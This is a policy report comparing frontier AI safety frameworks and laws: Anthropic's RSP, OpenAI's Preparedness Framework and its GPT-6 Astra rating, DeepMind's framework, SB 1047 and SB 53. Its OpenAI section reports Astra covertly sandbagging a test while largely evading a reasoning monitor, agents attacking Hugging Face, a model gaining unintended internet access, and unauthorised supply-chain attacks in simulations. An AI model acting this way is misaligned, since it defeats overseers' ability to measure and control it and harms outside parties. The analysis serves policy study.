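| 3.3 (26 May) | Rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 (8 July) | Revised the automated R&D threshold again, required Anthropic to disclose redactions, and limited the fully unredacted report to a group of at least 200 employees |

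Version 3.3 made the weapons threshold harder to reach. In version 3.0, the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" capable groups make weapons with the potential for catastrophes far worse than COVID-19. Now a model has to be able to stand in for the world-leading specialists such a group would otherwise need to recruit. The Risk Report of August 2026 concluded that Anthropic's models may give relevant groups significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold, as The Next Web noted. That conclusion would have been harder to defend under the earlier wording. The new wording is more precise, and Anthropic argues that it better reflects the real danger. But whatever the company's reasons, raising the threshold as its models approach it invites suspicion.

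The automated R&D threshold has proved even harder to define. Under version 3.4, it is met if Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It is also met if AI progress runs at double its normal rate, plausibly because of automated research, in a way that seems likely to lead to still faster progress. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of normal progress into one. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in effective compute, a year at double the rate is equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

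On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the filing with earlier documents. In August, Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated that Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Anthropic based its November decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, but did not specify which models.

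The consequences of this crossing have changed greatly. Under version 2.2, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress would have required, at minimum, security able to stop states from stealing its weights. Version 3.4 recommends that level of security to the industry, while Anthropic's own duties are the research, records, tests and reports in its plans. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications". Version 3.4 was still in force on 2 December, according to the policy page updated that day (Anthropic, 2026).

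### Criticisms and replies

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode accused Anthropic of abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange that followed. In it, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. He also listed decisions that had cost the company money, including its strict biological filters and the delay of Mythos.

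Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, expected some people to be upset that the policy no longer looked like a set of hard commitments. But he pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise it, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Earlier versions of the policy confirm this. This is a better defense against the charge of bad faith than against Achiam's complaint about the lack of a standard, because a government cannot rely on a rule that the regulated company may rewrite when it becomes burdensome.

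The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, took a middle position in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It judged that being honest about constraints was better than retaining commitments a company will not follow in practice. It welcomed the transparency of the Roadmap and Risk Reports, but noted that they still rely largely on Anthropic's own reporting. It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

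Outside reviews have reduced the problem of self-grading without solving it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the first Risk Report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated R&D was very low. To Anthropic's credit, the public could read this. But the terms of the reviews have varied. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, though it redacted nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a later study of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, disclosed that Anthropic had given METR far more access but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers could not check METR's published verdict.

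Critics have also called the levels vague. Anthropic never fully defined ASL-4, and in version 3.0 it stopped using safety levels to set future requirements because fixed lists of controls had proved too rigid. The "strong argument" that replaced those lists is even vaguer. Anthropic acknowledges in the same version that one party's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

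### Versions 1.0 and 3.4 against the five tests

| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic's models, from training to release | Its public models, plus internal ones that pose significantly greater risks |
| Measurement | Set intervals, a sixfold buffer and some tests named in advance | Evidence of Anthropic's choosing, reported every three to six months |
| Pass mark | Warning lines for ASL-3, none for ASL-4 | A strong argument that risk is contained, recommended to the industry |
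| Consequence of a fail | Pause until the safeguards are ready | Management decides, with a promised delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Outside verification | Mainly published results | Expert review in some cases, with published findings |

Version 3.4 does better on outside verification, and its reports describe the risks more fully, including those from models that only Anthropic's staff use. The reports also revealed the classifier gap. But Anthropic gave up the fixed link between a test result and a consequence, which was the purpose of an if-then commitment. Version 1.0 was never complete enough to govern the most capable models, but under it an official could at least have asked whether Anthropic had reached a warning line and whether it had paused.

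Version 3.3 was in force in June 2026, when the government restricted Claude Fable 5. An official could have used its list of four dangerous capabilities and its requirement for a strong argument about each, but would have needed experts to judge whether an argument was strong enough. Anthropic recommended that third parties make those judgments for the whole industry.

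## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's first policy, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both frameworks use capability thresholds, as Anthropic's does, but they differ on what a developer must do when a model crosses one. OpenAI's framework has faced the harder test, because in September 2026 the company released a model it had rated at the framework's top level of dangerous capability.

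### The scorecard of 2023

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and autonomy, meaning a model's ability to survive, copy itself or improve itself without human help. OpenAI would rate each category low, medium, high or critical, before and after safeguards, as Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reported. In the weapons category, a model was rated medium if it gave meaningfully more help with a known threat than a search engine, and high if it could enable someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, to create such a threat.

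OpenAI could deploy a model only if the worst of its four ratings after safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or below. Staff would repeat the tests each time effective compute doubled, whereas Anthropic waited for a fourfold increase. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff would review the results and make a recommendation. The company's leadership would then decide, and the board could overrule leadership's decisions.

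*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the time, welcomed the document but called it very vague in several places and its critical thresholds too high. The rating after safeguards was a weak point because the levels described what a model could do, while a filter only changes how often a user gets the dangerous answer. The scorecard did not specify how low that rate had to be for a model rated high to be rated medium. Still, the rule committed OpenAI to publishing a rating that outsiders could compare with its decision.

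### High and Critical

OpenAI replaced the scorecard in April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it promised a sharper focus on the most serious risks and clearer guidance on how it evaluates models. The new version dropped persuasion from the tracked categories. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk and planned to handle them through its usage rules instead.

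The new version also dropped the low and medium levels. High now means a model could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and Critical means it could open new ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle alone |
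| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably well-protected targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on them |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |
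| When OpenAI needs safeguards | Before release | During development as well |

*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* argued that the two lower levels had helped people compare how dangerous models were, even though neither restricted anything. The removal of the rating after safeguards was a larger loss. In its place, OpenAI required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that this wording would fit any level of danger equally well. OpenAI had not yet written the requirements for Critical models, and the 2025 text required the company to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

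OpenAI also added a clause that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

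This is an argument from marginal risk, and giving public notice is more honest than revising the requirements quietly. But OpenAI decides whether each condition holds. If several companies adopted the clause, one careless release could give all of them a reason to lower their requirements, even though each stayed slightly more careful than the least careful one.

### How OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra

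On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, which no model had received before.

The first evidence came from ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model may have memorised some of the answers. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one and used that to break in. Stronger evidence came from a test that OpenAI then built from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported before.

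OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack two widely used, well-protected products. They supervised it for safety but could not give it ideas. In the first trial, Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and after 29 hours could run its own code outside the browser's protective barrier. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the second trial, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control of an operating system within 12 hours.

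Irregular, an outside security company, tested GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on hard challenges rose from 17% to 39%, but that neither model solved any in the top "Elite" class. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

The Critical threshold refers to "many" hardened systems. OpenAI had shown success against two, and had no set number for deciding whether that was enough. It chose the higher rating, which required stronger safeguards, much as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4. This was the cautious reading, but another company could have cited Irregular's results and rated the same model High.

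Later evidence supported OpenAI. In December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described an attack on a simulated company network. The institute's staff had reviewed the network's security design and, as *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains, had not planted any way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, the fastest taking 5 hours 18 minutes and costing about $50. If the runs were independent, a model with a true success rate below about 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05).

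The test had limits. No security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result is good evidence about capability, which the Critical rating measures, but does not show whether the public version is safe. The result came three months after OpenAI released Astra.

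### Numbers in biology

In biology, OpenAI does compare scores with numerical thresholds, which it calls "indicative". It based most of the thresholds for High on the score that only the top fifth of human experts reach. The table gives Astra's results on the four tests for High.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
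| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. Astra crosses the threshold on the third test only because of that choice. OpenAI treated the model as High because three of its four results were above their thresholds. It did not apply the Critical level because Astra crossed none of the thresholds on the four tests for it. OpenAI set most of those thresholds with the help of a survey of 14 outside experts, described them as preliminary and expects to change them.

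A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities is reassuring only if the model tried to do well. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate errors, whereas it caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that underperformed covertly. Astra was following instructions in these tests, but the finding weakens every rating that depends on a low score, including OpenAI's judgement that Astra is below High for self-improvement.

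### The pauses and the release

OpenAI paused parts of its work several times that summer and autumn, but only once because of a capability threshold. On 7 August, it paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

The other pauses followed incidents. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped some frontier training for two weeks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported on 19 August that the company was rewriting its safety rules and had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, after tightening the training environment's security. After a research model gained limited internet access in September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from the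 20th until 1 October.

The July attack, in which OpenAI's agents harmed another company, exposed a gap in the framework. The rule requiring safeguards during development did not apply because OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical.

OpenAI released Astra to the public on 3 September but restricted its most dangerous skills. With GPT-5.6, it had first limited the whole model to selected companies. A small group of testers received access to Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI planned to extend this access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version completed 2.4% of requests to build a working demonstration of an attack, and the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%.

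For everyone else, OpenAI relied on several layers of protection:

- It trained Astra to refuse harmful requests. The model refused 91.5% of a set of deliberately deceptive cyber requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- Separate classifiers check requests and answers and can block a response, while OpenAI can restrict or ban suspicious accounts.
- Another monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions, and can pause the task. It does not cover one of OpenAI's programming interfaces, and it may act only after the harm has happened.

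Four private red-teaming organisations tested the safeguards and found no bypass that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI found some in its own searches and added protections against them. Evidence on the model's own behaviour is mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But on 28 September the AI Security Institute reported that, in its simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. The two sets of simulations tested different situations, so both findings could be true, and it is unclear which should carry more weight in a release decision.

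On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, use by staff and release to outsiders, with a review before a model enters the next stage. The reviews set when someone has to decide, but the reviewers still need to know how much risk is too much. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test whether their containment holds. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, a limit that is unusually easy to check because an outsider with access could time it. OpenAI is also introducing safety cases, which its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls an "aspirational north star".

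### Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels

Google DeepMind organises its framework around Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company does nothing to reduce it. The third version, from September 2025, covers these areas:

- Weapons: the model gives people with low or moderate resources enough help to raise the expected harm to a severe scale.
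- Cyberattacks: the model does the same for high-impact attacks.
- Manipulation: the model can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings.
- AI research: the model substantially speeds up AI progress or, at a higher level, can replace any Google team working on AI at a similar cost.
- Misalignment: the model reasons well enough that it might undermine human control. DeepMind describes its approach to this area as exploratory.

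DeepMind added manipulation to its framework five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its own. The companies therefore disagree about whether a model's ability to manipulate people should affect the decision to release it.

DeepMind's tests have an alert threshold below each critical level, to give the company time to prepare. Google reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. An alert leads to a response plan, which may include stopping deployment or development. If a model reaches a critical level, staff write a safety case for its release, and a governance body inside Google decides whether the case is adequate. For the AI research levels, DeepMind also reviews large-scale use by its own staff.

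OpenAI sets a stricter rule at its top level, where models with Critical capability require safeguards during development, whatever the company plans to do with them. DeepMind decides case by case, with a halt as one option, and can consider what other public models already offer. The February 2025 version of DeepMind's framework went further than OpenAI's competitor clause, because DeepMind's adoption of the whole framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar measures.

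### The five tests and the case for flexibility

| | OpenAI, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 | DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Frontier models, in development and at release | Frontier models at release, and during development if Critical | Frontier models at external release, plus some large-scale staff use |
| Measurement | Tests in four categories at each doubling of effective compute | Tests of OpenAI's choosing, plus expert judgement | Early-warning tests of DeepMind's choosing |
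| Pass mark | Medium or below after safeguards | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | A safety case that DeepMind judges adequate |
| Consequence of a fail | No release above medium, no further development above high | No release until safeguards suffice, and for Critical no further development | A response plan, which may include a halt |
| Outside verification | Audits at times that OpenAI chose | Testers that OpenAI selects | Testers that DeepMind selects |

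OpenAI began to strengthen the last row in November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors who will work inside the company, under rules on conflicts of interest and publication. This should help outsiders check OpenAI's evidence, but it cannot show whether that evidence was good enough.

For Astra, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. Both relied on an internal report, and the public has seen only a summary of it. The refusal rate shows how much was left to judgement. If each deceptive request had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten would get past the model's own refusals at least once about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915^10). The classifiers might then stop most of those attempts, and OpenAI deliberately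 made the requests hard. But in its posts in the weeks before the release, OpenAI did not say what success rate, for the model or for the whole system, would have delayed the release. OpenAI also wrote that it would not accept further decline in its ability to monitor models "beyond a limit", but did not state the limit.

Both companies have reasons for wanting this freedom. DeepMind called its first version exploratory and expected to change it as the science of evaluation improved. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026 written partly for EU law, says the Preparedness Framework is meant to advance that science and reflect the company's evolving practices. Astra's results support these reasons. A pass mark tied to ExploitBench would have been useless once a model scored 100%, and OpenAI retired several other tests that had become too easy or turned out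 to be flawed. In one biology test, early versions of the model worked out how many answers were correct from a label left in the test's settings.

However, these reasons justify changing the tests, but not leaving open how much risk may remain afterwards. OpenAI could, for example, commit to delaying a release if skilled testers get past the safeguards within a set number of hours, and keep that limit while it updates the attacks used in testing. The competitor clause points to a different motive, the concern that a fixed limit could hold back one company while its rivals release their models. That concern is reasonable, but a company cannot resolve it by grading its own safeguards.

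## California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and the dispute over compute thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their own rules and could rewrite them. In 2024, California's legislature tried to limit releases by law with Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them decide most of its content. Both bills use training compute to determine which models they cover. Newsom cited this use of compute as a main reason for the veto, and researchers still disagree about it.

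### How to calculate training compute

For a language model, the usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A token is a word or part of a word. To predict each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more per parameter. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

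A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This is below 10^25, the threshold above which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk and gives its developer extra duties. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same data needs about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold but below California's threshold of 10^26. To reach 10^26 on that data, a developer would need about 1.1 trillion parameters.

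An outsider who knows the hardware can check the figure another way. If 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, run at 40% of that speed for 90 days, they perform about 3.1 × 10^25 operations.

The 10^26 threshold comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Developers training models above it had to report their training runs and safety test results to the federal government. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The order did not forbid any release, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

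### SB 1047's release rule

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. A state agency would update the compute thresholds every year from 2027, but the dollar thresholds would change only with inflation. Falling compute prices could therefore have let large training runs escape the law. A run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million at $1 per 10^18 operations. If that price halved, the run would cost $50 million and fall outside the law, and the agency could not have lowered the cost threshold to cover it.

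The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same scale of harm from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

It did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so the bill was partly concerned with marginal risk.

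Before training a model, a developer had to have protections against theft, be able to shut the model down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would shut the model down, in enough detail for a third party to check easily whether the developer had followed it. Before release, the developer had to test the model, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place.

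Under SB 1047, a developer could not make a covered model available if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. The same rule applied to the developer's internal use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. From 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance every year. The state's Attorney General could ask a court to stop a violation. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the court could also impose a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or up to 30% for a repeat violation.

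SB 1047 therefore had a consequence and an outside check, which company frameworks mostly lacked. But it did not name a test, and the word "unreasonable" gave little guidance on what would pass. Courts often decide whether someone took reasonable care, but usually after an accident, when they know what went wrong. Under the bill, they would have considered, among other things, how a developer's protocol compared with those for similarly powerful models. If every developer had a weak protocol, that comparison would not have revealed the weakness. An official who wanted to stop a release in June 2026 could have taken the developer's protocol and test records to court, but would still have had to persuade a judge that the risk was unreasonable.

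### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and so applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model.

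The objection that small models can be just as dangerous is a reason for the law to cover more models, while the objection that its duties are too heavy for ordinary uses is a reason for it to require less. The second objection is only partly fair. The prohibition on release depended on the risk of critical harm, not on size, so a developer could have released a large but harmless model, though it would still have had to pay for the protocol, the tests and the annual audit.

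Supporters of the bill emphasised how few companies would bear that cost. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page supporting the bill, argued that most AI startups would have little or no new work to do and that leading developers already took many of the required precautions. In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he called for rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do and how they were developing.

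### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. The legislature drew on that report for SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* calls it a pared-down successor to SB 1047.

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the cost test. It counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the law covers the model. The main duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million.

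Such a developer must publish a framework that describes how it sets capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies, and how it reviews those thresholds and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how far outsiders were involved in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use. But SB 53 does not set any threshold or specify what result should prevent a release. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft noted that the bill did not prescribe "any particular standards" for developers' plans.

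SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable. If a company's framework says it will delay a model until certain safeguards are ready, and it releases the model without them, the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. This partly answers the complaint that developers' commitments are voluntary. However, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and the developer can change its promises. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and its reasons, so it could weaken a rule and release a model before the public learned of the change.

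SB 53 also has a narrower definition of a reportable incident. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours of any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, such as a model acting on its own without a user's request. SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It mostly covers events that have already hurt people or caused catastrophic damage. The exception is when a model, outside testing, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in by one company's AI agents into another company's systems, as happened with OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, would not be reportable on that basis alone.

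| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Models above 10^26 operations, with full duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Measurement | The developer's own tests, recorded so that others can repeat them | Whatever the developer's framework describes |
| Pass mark | No "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | None, beyond the developer's own thresholds |
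| Consequence of a fail | No release or staff use, enforceable in court | A penalty if the developer breaks its own framework |
| Outside verification | Annual independent audit | No required audit |

New York went through a similar change. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says she reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its text with California's law. She and the bill's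 sponsor, Alex Bores, then agreed on a compromise that used much of California's text.

Hochul's criticism had some merit, because the original rule was as vague as SB 1047's. But the compromise removed the rule instead of making it specific. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaced the original article with one that requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework. A $500 million revenue test replaced one based on the cost of compute, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

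New York kept some stricter provisions. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, which might eventually supply some of the missing detail. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must register by then, and the state's Attorney General has set up a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

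### How SB 53 is working

*Trust but Verify*, a 2026 report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a critical first step and a way out of a dilemma. If lawmakers act too early, they may lock in rules that do not work, and if they wait, serious harm may come first. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions and makes them disclose evidence that lawmakers can use later. It has already inspired laws in New York and Illinois, and the Illinois legislature added audits.

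The report also describes questions that California had still not settled a year after the law passed, including which companies it should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The public cannot yet judge compliance from official figures, because the state's first annual summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are not due until 2027.

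SB 53's "trust but verify" approach is weaker on verification than on trust. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, and would have to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law's text largely supports this objection. Officials receive reports and can sue over false statements, but SB 53 does not provide for routine inspections or for officials to run their own tests. John Bailey replies in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The pace of change is a good reason not to write specific tests into a statute, but it does not explain why only companies should run them.

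California's government has since moved back towards SB 1047. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported that OpenAI asked the state in August 2026 to expand the safeguards in SB 53. On 18 November, the state released recommendations for state-set baseline standards, independent testing from training to deployment, and power to order an emergency shutdown. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also lists a power to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. These are still proposals, and the baseline standards have yet to be written.

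### The case against compute thresholds

Critics first argue, as Ball did, that a fixed compute threshold misses increasingly capable models as algorithms and data improve. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, gives examples of small models that beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion.

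That comparison overstates the problem a little, because thresholds count operations, not parameters. Llama-3 8B has about 22 times fewer parameters than Falcon, but Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, against Falcon's 3.5 trillion. By the formula above, Llama-3 8B took 7.2 × 10^23 operations and Falcon took 3.8 × 10^24, a roughly fivefold difference that is still large enough to matter. If the compute needed for some dangerous ability halved every year, an ability that first appeared at 10^26 operations would need only 1.25 × 10^25 three years later, and a California law with a fixed threshold would no longer cover new models that had it.

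The next premise is that computation during use also adds capability. A model can reason for longer before it answers, or make many attempts at a task, without more training compute. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning but not this later computation. Legislators could include it, but the total would then depend on how much computation each customer used, which a developer cannot know before release.

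Hooker's broadest objection is that compute is a poor proxy for danger, and Achiam agrees. Hooker points out that none of the policies explained why it set its threshold at 10^25 or 10^26, and that some harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private data, already occur in models trained with far less compute. A vague counting rule is also easier to evade. For example, a developer could train a small model on text generated by a large one and leave the large model's compute out of the total. SB 53 does not specify whether that compute counts.

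Hooker recommends a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover a set percentage of each year's models, and an index that combines several measures of risk. Automatic adjustment would account for rising compute. But a developer could not be sure before training where the threshold would fall, and the percentage does not measure how dangerous the models above or below the threshold are.

### The case for compute thresholds

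Defenders of compute thresholds reply that a regulator needs a trigger it can apply before a model is trained. At that stage, a developer can estimate compute from the planned number of parameters and amount of data, but it cannot yet test the model's abilities. This mattered for SB 1047, whose first duties applied before training.

Compute is also relatively easy to check. An inspector can compare a developer's figure with its chips, electricity use or cloud bills. Yo Shavit, an AI policy researcher who defends compute thresholds, proposed in 2023 that chips save occasional snapshots of a model's weights so that inspectors could verify a developer's account of its training. Transformer adds that few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about its size when they had a good chance of getting caught.

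A third argument for thresholds is that they spare small developers. Without a threshold, Transformer argues, a regulator would have to demand expensive tests of every new model, and only the largest companies could afford them. SB 53 gets some of this protection from its revenue test instead, so a new company with billions of dollars from investors but few customers could train a model above 10^26 operations and have to produce only a basic report on it, with no safety framework.

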